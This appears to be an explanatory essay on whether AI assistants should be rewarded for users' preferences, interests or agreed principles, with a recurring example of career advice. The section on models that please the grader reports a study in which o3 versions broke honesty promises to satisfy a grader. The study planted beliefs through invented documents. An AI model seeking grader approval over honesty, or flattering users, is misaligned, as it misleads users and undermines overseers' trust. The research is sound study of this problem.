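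For a fiduciary, loyalty means putting the client's interests before one's own, and care means being well informed before acting. Lawyers disagree about whether a loyal fiduciary should follow the client's directions or use discretion to serve the client's best interests. Benthall and Shekman favour the best-interests approach for AI, because instructions to a complex system are always incomplete. An email provider, for example, may keep deleted messages for a short time in case the user deleted them by accident.

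They propose six steps for designing or auditing such a system. Applied to Mara's question, the steps might look like this:

| Step | What the designer has to settle | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The role the system plays | Advice on careers and small businesses |
| Identification | Whose interests it serves | Mara's, and not those of a lender who advertises on the service |
| Assessment | What is good for her in that context | Enough income, manageable debt and work she values |
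| Aggregation | How to balance several users' interests | Warnings that help reckless users without frightening cautious ones |
| Loyalty | Whether the system serves those interests | It never recommends a loan because the developer earns a commission |
| Care | Whether the design meets a professional standard | The developer has studied what happens to people who follow the advice |

The standard of care in trust law includes the prudent investor rule, which requires trustees to invest according to modern portfolio theory. Benthall and Shekman imagine a "prudent user rule" based on research into addiction and well-being. Under this rule, a court could find a company negligent for treating engagement as a measure of users' interests, even if the company sincerely believed it was one.

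A fiduciary might also be more patient than the user. Suppose the user would get 10 units of benefit from spending some money today, or 16 from having it in five years. A user who discounts benefits by 10% for each year of delay values the later benefit at 16 × 0.9⁵, or about 9.4, and spends the money. A fiduciary who discounts by only 5% a year values it at about 12.4 and recommends saving. The fiduciary has accepted everything the user values and changed only the discount for delay. This corrects a mistake if the user's impatience was an error, but otherwise it replaces a preference.

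*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) notes that the law does not yet impose such duties on chatbots. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that developers nevertheless owe them to long-term users of an assistant, because the developer controls the system, users can't adequately protect themselves, and the assistant invites their trust by presenting itself as acting for them. Lange adds a duty of candour, which requires developers to tell users about important changes, and a duty of good faith, which limits what developers may use their power for.

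Good faith limits how far the fiduciary model can support rewards based on interests. In one of Lange's examples, a developer makes an assistant push back more often, purely for the users' benefit. The developer announces the change and expects to lose business. Lange thinks the developer still exceeds its authority if users did not agree to the change, even if it is right about what is good for them. A trustee who invests competently but follows her own ideology exceeds her authority in the same way. On this account, a fiduciary may pursue a client's interests only within the terms the client has accepted.

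### Objections and replies

People who agree on a list of goods can still disagree about how to weigh them. Security and independence are both good for Mara, but we can't tell from the list how much of one is worth giving up for the other. Laukkonen and colleagues concede that some cultures reject even physical safety and individual agency as values. Benthall and Shekman reply that a designer has to assess only the interests that belong to a particular role. A financial adviser, for example, doesn't need a theory of the good life. This reply is less useful for a general assistant, because people may ask it about anything.

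The developer could instead reward only what the main theories agree on. Hedonists, desire theorists and objective list theorists all have reason to want Mara to know that her savings may run out, whatever they think of her plan. The developer can reward reply B for naming this risk without also rewarding advice to stay in her job. This is a more modest aim than maximising her well-being, and many pairs of replies would get equal scores.

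Conflicts between people's interests are a more serious problem. Suppose Mara's business is failing and she asks how to hide its debts from a lender. Hiding them might be good for her and bad for the lender. Gabriel argues that it could be wrong to scapegoat an innocent person even if this averted violence and served the interests of society as a whole, so adding up everyone's interests is not enough.

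Human fiduciaries face such cases too, and they may not do everything that would benefit a client. A lawyer, for example, may not help a client commit fraud. A fiduciary whose clients have conflicting interests also has a duty of impartiality, which forbids favouritism and self-dealing. But Benthall and Shekman note that this duty does not require equal treatment, and it does not protect the lender, who is not a client. Anderson and colleagues would add constraints against harming others. The developer needs principles of justice to choose these constraints. An estimate of Mara's interests can't supply those principles, and neither can her preferences, since she may also want to hide her debts. The objection therefore shows that interests need to be supplemented, but it gives no reason to return to preferences.

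Developers may also present their own interests as the user's. A company that mainly wants revenue could claim that long conversations are good for lonely people, then discount users' complaints. Developers who rely on preferences face a similar temptation, since they can count every return visit as a revealed preference.

Lange sees no conflict of interest in measures that track benefit to users. Satisfaction scores do this imperfectly, and a company that relies on them may simply be making a mistake. It becomes disloyal if it knowingly leaves a flaw in place because fixing it would reduce engagement. Engagement measures tied to revenue create a conflict of interest from the start, and Lange considers this a breach of loyalty even if nobody is harmed. Likewise, a trustee who invests a client's money in a venture she profits from is in breach even if the venture succeeds.

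The developer must remove such a conflict if possible. Otherwise it must stop the conflict from influencing its decisions, for example through separate teams and independent reviews, and if that fails it must give up the activity. Lange thinks this is harder for AI companies than for financial advisers, because an adviser's commission is separate from the advice, whereas the assistant itself may have learned to increase engagement. It is also unclear who would make a company comply, since its directors have duties to shareholders. Benthall and Shekman answer that if the law imposed duties to users, breaking them would cost shareholders money. Without such a law, users depend largely on the company's restraint.

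Finally, Mill's objection to outsiders also applies to developers, because what is true of most people may be false of Mara. Suppose 70% of businesses like hers fail, and a developer therefore rewards discouraging replies. But two customers have promised Mara work. If such promises are three times as common among businesses that survive as among those that fail, her odds of success rise from 30:70 to 90:70, a probability of about 56%. Benthall and Shekman acknowledge that professional standards can also hide real differences between people. Under the prudent investor rule, for example, a trustee may not have to sell shares in companies that a client objects to on political grounds.

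The duty of care provides a partial answer, because a careful adviser would ask Mara about her customers before giving an opinion. A developer can reward replies that ask for missing facts. Laukkonen and colleagues also want assistants to express uncertainty and explain trade-offs instead of confidently telling users what to do. Questions won't remove every error, since Mara can't fully convey in a few messages how much she dreads her job.

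## How interests can be estimated and turned into a reward

Unlike a trustee, who can look up what a client's investments earned, a developer who wants to reward an assistant for serving Mara's interests has no such figure and has to choose something measurable that tends to go with well-being. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, sort the long-term effects of assistants into four areas: thinking skills, relationships, emotional health, and identity and agency. Laukkonen and colleagues cite research that divides flourishing into health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships. Psychologists have questionnaires for most of these, but training needs scores for many thousands of replies long before anyone knows how the users' lives turned out.

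The available signals differ mainly in how long the developer has to wait for them.

| Signal | What it measures | When | Who supplies it | How it enters training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-reply markers | Features of a reply that psychologists link to well-being | Right after the reply | Raters or a judge model | A score for each reply |
| Written standard | How well a reply fits the developer's principles | Right after the reply | A judge model | Scores or rankings of replies |
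| Outcome prediction | The likely result of the conversation | During the conversation | A model that has learned from past outcomes | A reward for each step |
| Comparison of conversations | Which conversation led to less regret or more clarity | When the outcome is known | Users or raters | A reward for the whole conversation |
| Follow-up questionnaire | Reported well-being | Days or weeks later | Users | Tests of a model, and perhaps later a reward |
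| Empowerment | The range of futures the user can bring about | Before and after the advice | A model of the user's situation | A reward for widening the range |

### Markers in a single reply

Anderson and colleagues consider single-reply markers the easiest of these signals to collect. These markers include whether a reply helps a person live with uncertainty instead of settling the matter too early, whether it invites the person to see things from someone else's perspective, and whether it keeps emotional support separate from agreement. Reply A fails the last test because it supports Mara by praising her plan. Reply B could pass it by acknowledging how much she dislikes her job before naming the risk.

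Developers could fit a reward model to these scores much as they do with ordinary ratings. But the markers are based on psychological studies of people's emotions and habits of thought, not of chatbot replies. Anderson and colleagues say researchers still have to check the markers against outcomes that matter.

A marker may be only weakly related to well-being. Suppose the correlation is 0.2, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The marker then accounts for 0.2², or 4%, of the variation in well-being between users. If training raises the marker by two standard deviations, a large change, the best prediction is that well-being rises by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 standard deviations. Even this prediction assumes that the marker causes the improvement. If people who are already doing well tend to ask questions that get thoughtful replies, training could raise the marker without helping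 anyone.

### Written standards and AI judges

A developer can also have a judge model estimate users' interests with a rubric. Suppose the rubric for Mara's question is a checklist of ten yes-or-no items, such as whether the reply asks about her savings and whether it leaves the decision to her. If reply A meets three items and reply B meets seven, their interest estimates are 0.3 and 0.7.

These estimates are quick to produce and require no data about Mara's later life. Without that data, they measure only how well each reply fits the developer's beliefs about good advice. Benthall and Shekman accept that a designer may use machine learning to represent people's best interests, and they treat the prudent investor rule as a model of an expert standard because it has scientific backing. A checklist for career advice would need similar backing to deserve similar trust.

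Anthropic and OpenAI both publish standards that mention users' long-term interests. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants Claude to have. It asks Claude to give weight to "the long-term flourishing of the user" without being paternalistic, and to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Claude should not encourage people to rely on it when this isn't in their interest. The test is partly based on informed preference: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection." For example, a user who wants a piece of code but doesn't want to learn how to write it may endorse relying on Claude, while a user who has said they want to become a better programmer may not.

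The constitution also includes the hope that people will leave conversations "feeling better off". Mara might well feel better off after reading A, so a judge model that applied this phrase alone could choose the wrong reply. Other passages, which condemn flattery and call for honesty about unwelcome facts, support choosing B.

Anthropic uses Claude's constitution at various stages of training, according to *Claude’s new constitution*, the announcement that accompanied it. Claude uses the constitution to write training conversations and rank possible responses, and the results can help train later models. In the announcement, Anthropic does not disclose how much the rankings depend on users' well-being, or whether it compares the rankings with what later happens to users.

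OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised it in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI describes the first as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them", as quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI thus starts from people's own aims, but an assistant that helped Mara understand her choice would have to tell her about her savings. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version, also calls for critical feedback and for helping users "make their own best decisions".

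OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) restated a commitment to optimise replies for "user benefit and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) finds the October version similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Mara's question is one such case, because her wish to start a business and her need for a warning are both reasonable.

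OpenAI discloses less about how the Spec affects training. It calls the document "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it describes the behaviour the company wants, not how the company produces it. OpenAI has released a set of test scenarios that cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible. Outsiders can use them to check a model's behaviour but not to find out what its reward contained. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, reports that OpenAI's current models do not yet fully reflect the October version and that the company is exploring new training methods.

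Denton and colleagues point out that even methods based on written principles usually judge one output at a time, so they can miss harmful patterns that build up over weeks, such as repeated reassurance.

### From a whole conversation to each reply

To catch such patterns, a developer can wait until the outcome is known and ask which of two conversations led to less regret or more clarity. Earlier experiments with hindsight used simulated outcomes, but here real users would supply them. The Bradley-Terry formula still works when it compares whole conversations instead of replies. Anderson and colleagues consider this the most expensive form of training signal, because developers have to collect outcomes over time. Its advantage is that nobody has to decide which reply caused the harm.

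Clarity and regret can both mislead. Mara may feel very clear about her plan because the assistant has convinced her of something false. If she leaves her job and the business fails, she can see what she lost by leaving. If she stays, she never finds out whether the business would have succeeded, so any regret about staying is based on a guess.

Training is also slow when one score arrives after dozens of replies, because a low score counts against the good replies as well as the bad ones. A developer can speed it up with a value model, which learns from past conversations to predict the outcome of a conversation from what has been said so far. If the prediction rises after a reply, that reply probably helped.

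Potential-based shaping, a technique from 1999, turns these predictions into rewards without changing which behaviour is best. After each reply, the assistant receives an extra reward:

extra reward = γ × Φ(conversation after the reply) − Φ(conversation before the reply)

Here the potential Φ is the predicted outcome, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before it. The potential is zero once the actual outcome has arrived. Suppose γ is 1 and the value model predicts an outcome of 0.5 when Mara asks her question. The table shows two possible conversations, which end in outcomes of 0.8 and 0.2.

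| First reply | Reward after first reply | Reward after second reply | Reward when the outcome arrives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 | 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 | 0.3 |
| A | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 | 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 | −0.3 |

Without shaping, the assistant would receive 0.8 or 0.2 at the end and nothing before. With shaping, it learns after one reply that B was a better start. The two conversations still differ by 0.6, because every prediction along the way enters the total once with a plus and once with a minus. Only the outcome and the first prediction remain:

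total = outcome − Φ(start)

The assistant can't affect the first prediction, since Mara's question comes before anything it writes. The same cancellation happens when γ is below 1, but the outcome counts for less the later it arrives.

The cancellation also protects against errors in the value model. If the model wrongly predicts 0.9 after reply B, the three rewards become 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1, which still add up to 0.3. A bad prediction can slow learning, but it doesn't change which conversation has the highest total reward.

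As Anderson and colleagues stress, shaping helps to assign credit but does not specify the goal. If the outcome were whether Mara renewed her subscription, the same formula would spread that reward over the replies just as well. The guarantee also requires the developer to learn the real outcome. A developer who never hears from Mara again might use the last prediction instead. The value model's errors then no longer cancel, and the assistant can earn more reward by producing conversations that the model overrates.

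### Asking users weeks later

Psychologists have long measured well-being with questionnaires, and Anderson and colleagues suggest two. The Satisfaction with Life Scale consists of five statements about one's life as a whole. People rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7, so totals range from 5 to 35. The PERMA Profiler measures positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, with answers from 0 to 10. The first questionnaire suits a life-satisfaction theory of well-being, while the second is closer to an objective-list theory. The second still relies on people's own reports of how much of each good they have.

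Anderson and colleagues would send follow-ups only to users who opt in, days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate models, and would use them for training only after validation. Anderson and colleagues recommend the two questionnaires for whole studies, along with questions about the particular decision. Mara, for example, might report whether she has left her job and how long her savings will last.

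One piece of advice has a small effect compared with everything else in a person's life, so a developer could learn almost nothing from a single answer from Mara about whether reply B helped her. A study can average over many people. Suppose one version of an assistant raises life satisfaction by half a point on the 5-to-35 scale, and people's scores have a standard deviation of 6. The developer would need about 2,260 people using each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

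Denton and colleagues add that long-term outcomes are hard to trace to particular features of a model, because many other things also influence users. A developer who assigns versions at random can learn which version does more good on average, but not which of its replies made the difference. Diary studies and panels that follow people over time are also hard to scale. Their results usually arrive after the developer has built the model, and rarely influence its objectives or training data.

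Missing answers can distort even a large study. Suppose 1,000 people leave their jobs to start businesses after reading reply A, and 300 of the businesses survive. Half of the successful owners answer the follow-up, but only a tenth of the others do, perhaps because they are embarrassed or have stopped using the assistant. The developer receives 150 reports of success and 70 of failure, a success rate of 68% instead of the true 30%. Surveying more people would not correct this if the two groups kept answering at the same rates.

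Privacy is also a problem, because a developer has to store Mara's conversation and link it to later information about her money and mood to connect advice with its results. Anderson and colleagues want developers to collect as little as possible, though asking fewer people for less information makes the data less complete. They also argue that current practice is worse, since companies already shape people's lives by optimising engagement, without any audit. Consent isn't always informed either. As Benthall and Shekman note, most users don't read the contracts they accept online, and a system that maximises clicks can learn to present choices in ways that elicit uninformed consent.

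Return visits are far easier to collect than questionnaire answers, but they are a poor substitute. Recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and video sites, illustrate the problem. Denton and colleagues recount that platforms first optimised clicks, views and likes. When these turned out to diverge from users' longer-term interests, many platforms switched to measures such as long-term retention, which they treated as a sign of lasting satisfaction. But retention still measures use, and optimising it can leave problems such as addiction untouched or make them worse.

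### Keeping options open

Empowerment, a measure from research on artificial agents, avoids asking what Mara wants or how she feels. It measures how much influence her actions have over her own future. The general definition is the largest possible amount of information that her actions could carry about the situation that results:

empowerment = maximum of I(actions; later situation)

The letter I stands for mutual information, and the maximum is over all the ways Mara could choose her actions. When each action has only one possible result, the maximum is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different situations she can reach. If she has a job and savings, she might be able to reach eight situations within a year, which gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If she has left the job and spent the savings, she might be able to reach only two, which gives 1 bit.

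A developer could reward advice that keeps this number high. That requires a model of what Mara can do, but not a ranking of the results. The reward would favour B if the warning led her to keep some savings in reserve, and it fits the Model Spec's aim of helping people act for themselves.

The developer still has to decide which situations count as different, since eight similar office jobs could count as eight options or as one. A more serious problem is that many things people value require giving up options. Starting a business, marrying and having children all rule out other ways of living, and an assistant that maximised empowerment might discourage each of them. The measure is more plausible as a warning of losses that are hard to reverse than as an estimate of how well someone's life is going.

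### Combining interests with preferences

None of these signals is good enough to use alone, and few people would want an assistant that ignored what users asked for. Denton and colleagues don't want to replace immediate preferences with a single fixed idea of long-term welfare. They want training methods to identify where the two conflict and how to balance them. The simplest way is a weighted average:

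mixed reward = (1 − w) × preference score + w × interest estimate

Here w is the weight on interests, between 0 and 1. The 73 votes for reply A put its preference score about 1 above B's, so call the scores 1 and 0. The interest estimates from the checklist are 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B. With equal weights, A gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 and B gets 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so A still wins comfortably. B overtakes A only when

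0.7w > (1 − w) + 0.3w

which means that w has to exceed 1/1.4, or about 0.71.

If the developer records the number of checklist items each reply meets instead of the proportion, the estimates become 3 and 7. B then wins when w exceeds 0.2, even though the replies, raters and judge are the same. A company's promise to give users' interests half the weight would therefore be ambiguous, because at that weight B loses if the developer records proportions and wins if it records counts.

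The developer can put both scores on a common scale by dividing each by its standard deviation across many replies. The choice between proportions and counts then makes no difference. But the developer still has to decide how much weight to give a typical difference in liking compared with a typical difference in estimated benefit. Standardising also ignores accuracy, so even if most of the variation in the interest estimates is noise, they end up with the same spread as a well-measured preference.

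Anderson and colleagues also propose setting limits. The developer might maximise the preference score among replies whose interest estimate is at least 0.5. This excludes A and leaves B, and a minimum of 5 out of 10 gives the same result. With a limit, nobody has to decide how much liking is worth a given amount of benefit, but someone has to choose the limit, and only preferences count among the replies that meet it. Anderson and colleagues would also let the weights depend on the context and on the role the user has chosen. Interests could count for more if Mara had asked for a coach than if she had asked for a concierge.

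### Models that learn to please the grader

All of these methods assume that an assistant that scores well on interests has learned to serve them. But Laukkonen and colleagues mention that even when developers specify the right objective, a model may learn a different one that merely correlates with it during training. One such objective is the approval of the grader, meaning whatever process scores the model's output. In one transcript, a user asked OpenAI's o3 model for an odd number, but the prompt also contained data showing that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model decided to satisfy the grader.

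Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested how common it is for models to seek a grader's approval. A model that wants the grader's approval behaves just like one that wants to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. So the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, gave models false beliefs in which the grader and the developers wanted different things. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If each copy then does what it was taught the grader rewards, the model is seeking the grader's approval.

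They applied the method to versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a coding task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

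Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the later versions more often followed the grader over users, developers and an invented European law. When the conflict did not involve the grader, the models' choices changed little during training. This suggests that training made them more sensitive to the grader in particular, rather than to the documents in general.

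The researchers limit their claims to the settings they tested, most of which involved coding, where a model can easily learn what earns a reward. They think a model trained on human ratings of conversations might focus more on rewards in conversations than in code, but they did not test this. These versions of o3 also had not gone through the safety training that finished products receive.

If the tendency does extend to advice, changing the reward from preferences to interests would not remove it. An assistant that seeks approval flatters Mara when raters reward flattery and warns her when a judge rewards warnings, perhaps about risks that hardly apply to her. Waiting for real outcomes makes deception harder, because nothing the assistant says can restore savings she has lost. But it could still influence her answers to a questionnaire, for instance by telling her that her decision was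 wise shortly before she fills it in.

More varied training examples may not solve the problem either. A model that correctly predicts what the grader wants gets a high reward on the new examples too, so training would tend not to change it. A developer could instead run the same experiment on advice. One copy of the assistant would learn that graders reward warnings and users want encouragement, and another would learn that graders reward encouragement and users want warnings. If both copies gave Mara the kind of advice they had learned graders reward, the developer would know that the assistant's apparent concern for her depended on what it expected to be rewarded for.

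## The case for agreed principles in place of both

Some researchers think developers should reward AI replies that follow principles which the people affected have agreed on, or could agree on, instead of replies that satisfy users' preferences or serve their interests. A pharmacist works in a similar way. She fills prescriptions correctly, warns people about dangerous drug combinations and keeps their records private, but she doesn't try to maximise her customers' satisfaction or well-being. Patients, legislators and the profession worked out these duties over time, and she can follow them without a theory of what makes a customer's life go well.

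### Why preferences make a poor target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences can't be the final target of training because they are often incomplete, they change, and people construct them from reasons and values.

A reward is a single number, so any two options either get the same reward or one gets more. But people can't always rank two options or judge them equal. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy, where they are at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The two options may be good and bad in such different ways that the person has no ranking of them.

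This is different from a tie. Suppose Mara can't decide between her job and her business, so a developer gives each a score of 5. Her employer then offers her an extra $10 a month, which raises the job's score to 5.01, above the business. But Mara would probably be as torn as before, and no pair of scores can represent that. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest, developers could mark such cases with several scores or a range, but they would still have to decide what the assistant should do when it finds one.

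People's preferences also change for reasons other than learning new facts. Some people practise an art form to come to appreciate it, or adopt a new way of life, and their later preferences are no better informed than their earlier ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that the developer needs a standard outside the person's preferences to decide which ones to serve.

Finally, a comparison records which option a person chose but not how they reached that choice. In the model that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, people first evaluate their options by separate standards, such as honesty or kindness, then weigh these standards against each other where they can, and then choose. Suppose two raters prefer reply A to reply B, one because she admires people who take risks and the other because B sounded cold. If the assistant rewrites B in a warmer tone, only the second rater will switch. A reward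 model could not have predicted this from their original votes, which were identical.

An assistant constantly meets cases that nobody has rated, and people's reasons are a better guide to those cases than their past choices. A defender of stated preferences could collect more votes, this time with a warmer version of B, but that works only for one case at a time.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept preference rewards for narrow tasks. People buying groceries or planning a trip usually know how to trade quality against cost, or time against comfort. A reward learned from their choices is then adequate, as long as the system does only that job and nobody treats the reward as a measure of what people want overall. Career advice from an assistant that someone uses for years falls outside these limits.

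### The norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would train each system to follow the norms of its role rather than people's preferences. They point out that RLHF already does something like this. InstructGPT's raters judged which replies were more helpful, truthful or harmless, not which they personally wanted to receive, so their choices were evidence about those standards. On this account, developers can keep much of their data and training methods, but they have misdescribed what the data are for.

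For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't presume to know what someone wants, and it recognises that some choices have no best answer. It respects the person's values and lets them develop, and it won't help the person harm others. In Mara's case, it would tell her that her savings may run out, so that she can make an informed choice, but it would not pretend to know whether independence is worth the risk. Reply B meets this standard if it leaves the decision to her. A reply that told her to stay in her job would fail the standard, even if staying would probably be better for her.

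Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its norms, rather than have the developer define its role alone. They imagine a survey that asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most users say yes, so a developer who adds up their preferences builds it. In a negotiation, the copyright holders would also take part and could claim a veto.

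The main theoretical argument for adding up preferences is a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that each person's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility, that the AI system's do too, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. The system's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the individual ones:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that the axioms require complete preferences, which people often lack. Comparing one person's utility with another's also takes a moral judgement that the theorem doesn't supply. They expect people to agree much more easily on a few norms than on a scale for ranking every outcome.

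People may fail to agree even on norms. Where a system hardly affects outsiders, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see little harm in this, since each group can run its own system by its own rules. Where a system could harm outsiders, they hope the parties will at least negotiate minimal safety standards. A developer can also train on the norms people would accept if they bargained. This takes less work than holding a negotiation, but it relies on the developer's guess about the outcome.

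### Public justification

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see the main benefits of negotiated norms as practical. Gabriel and the philosopher Geoff Keeling give a moral argument for a similar conclusion, in a 2024 book chapter and then in *A Matter of Principle* (2025). Their argument relies on public justification, an idea from political philosophy. A rule is publicly justified if everyone subject to it has good enough reason to accept it, given their own reasonable beliefs. A law against Sunday work that rests only on a divine command fails this test, because atheists have no reason to accept it. A law that guarantees everyone a weekly day of rest might pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* explains that the idea concerns which reasons justify coercion. It does not require a public debate, although a debate can help uncover the reasons.

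The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An assistant affects its user, its developer and the rest of society, and it can favour one of them unfairly at another's expense.
2. To recognise unfair favour, the developer needs a standard for what each party may claim.
3. People disagree about value, so a standard that rests on one view of the good life gives many of them no reason to accept it.
4. The developer owes the people affected a justification that they can accept.
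5. People who disagree about value can still have reason to accept principles that result from a fair process.
6. The developer should therefore train the assistant to follow such principles.

The second step rules out some familiar targets. One is the proposal that assistants should be helpful, honest and harmless, which its inventors at Anthropic ultimately based on human interests. Gabriel and Keeling (2024) object in *Value Alignment* that the proposal doesn't define "interests", even though a person's health and wishes can conflict, and that it gives inadequate guidance when helping one person harms another. If Mara asks for a competitor's private messages, the assistant should not weigh her gain against the competitor's loss, because the competitor has a right to privacy.

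One can object to the fourth step because philosophers developed the idea of public justification for laws, which the state enforces, whereas Mara can ignore the assistant or close the app. Schuster and Kilov (2025) reply in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* that an AI system can operate at such a scale that it amounts to a form of governance. Their reply is convincing for systems that help allocate donor organs or sentence criminals. It is less convincing for advice, although a developer that decides how an assistant talks about debt does influence millions of people who had no say in the decision.

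The fifth step depends on what counts as a fair process. Google DeepMind (2020), in a summary of Gabriel's earlier work, lists three candidates. Developers could look for principles that people support for different reasons, known as an overlapping consensus. Human rights are a promising example, since people have defended them from within African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. Developers could also ask people to choose principles behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing what position they will occupy. Or they could combine people's views by voting or another method from social choice theory.

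### Expertise or legitimacy

Schuster and Kilov distinguish two reasons to accept a decision that people think is wrong. One is that whoever made it probably knows better, as a surgeon does. The other is that it came from a legitimate procedure, such as an election. They argue that current training methods provide neither reason when an AI system makes morally controversial decisions.

The case for expertise relies on the wisdom of crowds. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if each voter independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. But if a shared prejudice lowers each voter's chance to 40%, the majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time. With photographs, researchers can detect such errors by checking who is in the picture, but nobody can check in the same way whether a car should endanger an old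 passenger to save a young pedestrian.

The case for legitimacy fails for a different reason. Schuster and Kilov ask whether a history of substance abuse should affect someone's place on a waiting list for an organ. In a referendum on this, voters would debate a policy and know what they were voting for. Raters who judge individual cases don't know which policy a model will learn from their answers, and can't find out how they affected it.

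Written principles reduce this problem. In 2023, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. They added 1,127 statements to an existing list and cast 38,252 votes on the statements. They largely agreed on most of them, but two groups disagreed on others, such as whether an AI system should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and whether it should put the common good before individual rights.

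Schuster and Kilov praise the attempt but think it legitimises only the list of rules. Suppose a system that advises judges learns the rule about the common good and then recommends long prison sentences for minor drug offences. The people who voted for the rule could not have foreseen this, and may be unable to find out how the system reached its recommendations.

Legislators can't foresee every application of a law either, and people still accept the law. The difference is that judges have to give reasons, and people can appeal. Schuster and Kilov's proposal similarly compares AI systems to unelected public health officials, whose decisions people accept because elected bodies oversee the officials and because the officials can give reasonable justifications that others can contest. An AI system would have to meet both conditions, and its stated reasons would have to be the ones that produced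 its decision.

### Asking people what they value, and when

A short rule can also be too vague to guide an assistant. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) criticises developers who write values as loose text and rely on a language model to interpret them. Such a system can end up following political slogans, and a moderator that applies a plain rule against slurs may ban members of a minority for using one they have reclaimed. Preference rankings are more precise but leave out people's reasons.

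Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which record more structure: what a value is for, how it supports other values, and how it applies in new situations. One version represents a value as a policy about what to pay attention to. A developer who used it for career advice might ask people what a good adviser should pay attention to when a client is about to give up a salary. One person might mention how long the client's savings will last, and another whether the plan excites the client or just offers an escape. The developer could then ask which matters more for someone with children, or for someone who has already resigned. The answers would form a set of values, and describe when each applies, instead of one ranking of replies.

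Moral graph elicitation, which Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman introduced in 2024, is part of this work. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe it as a way to reconcile people's differing values through moral reflection, and count it among the first steps towards training assistants on explicit principles. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models in general are "still mostly theoretical" and have few implementations, so their advantage over written rules is mainly a prediction that they will work better in unfamiliar cases.

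### Does the client's good come back in?

An adviser has to know which risks are worth mentioning, so the principle "be a good adviser" is less neutral between theories of well-being than it sounds. Anyone who writes a rule that the assistant must disclose serious risks has already assumed that losing one's savings is bad and that losing an afternoon is not. Critics can argue that agreed principles still depend on an estimate of the client's interests, which is merely left unstated.

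Supporters can accept part of this. Gabriel and Keeling expect that when parts of a person's well-being conflict, users and principles that society chooses for each kind of use will guide the assistant. Interests then still matter, but the developer no longer has the final say on what they are. The principles can also be much less detailed than a theory of well-being, because they can cover only points on which the main theories agree, such as Mara's need to know about her savings.

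### Minorities

A majority can choose principles that harm a minority. Suppose an assistant has 100 users, and a rule would require it to warn them about debt. The warning would annoy 90 of them, leaving each 1 unit worse off, and help the other 10 keep their homes, leaving each 5 units better off. If everyone votes for what suits them, the rule loses by 90 votes to 10.

Whether people would accept the rule behind a veil of ignorance depends on how they reason. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 100 users expects 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 5 = −0.4 units from the rule, and would reject it if they cared only about the average. Harsanyi used this kind of reasoning to defend giving everyone's utility equal weight. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off would accept the rule.

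*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 2,508 participants. Participants behind the veil, who didn't know their own position, chose principles that prioritise the worst-off more often than those who knew theirs, and were more likely to endorse such principles on reflection. The researchers attribute the difference to greater concern for fairness, not to political views or attitudes to risk. This suggests that a well-designed process can protect the 10 users better than a vote, though it doesn't guarantee that everyone behind the veil will protect them.

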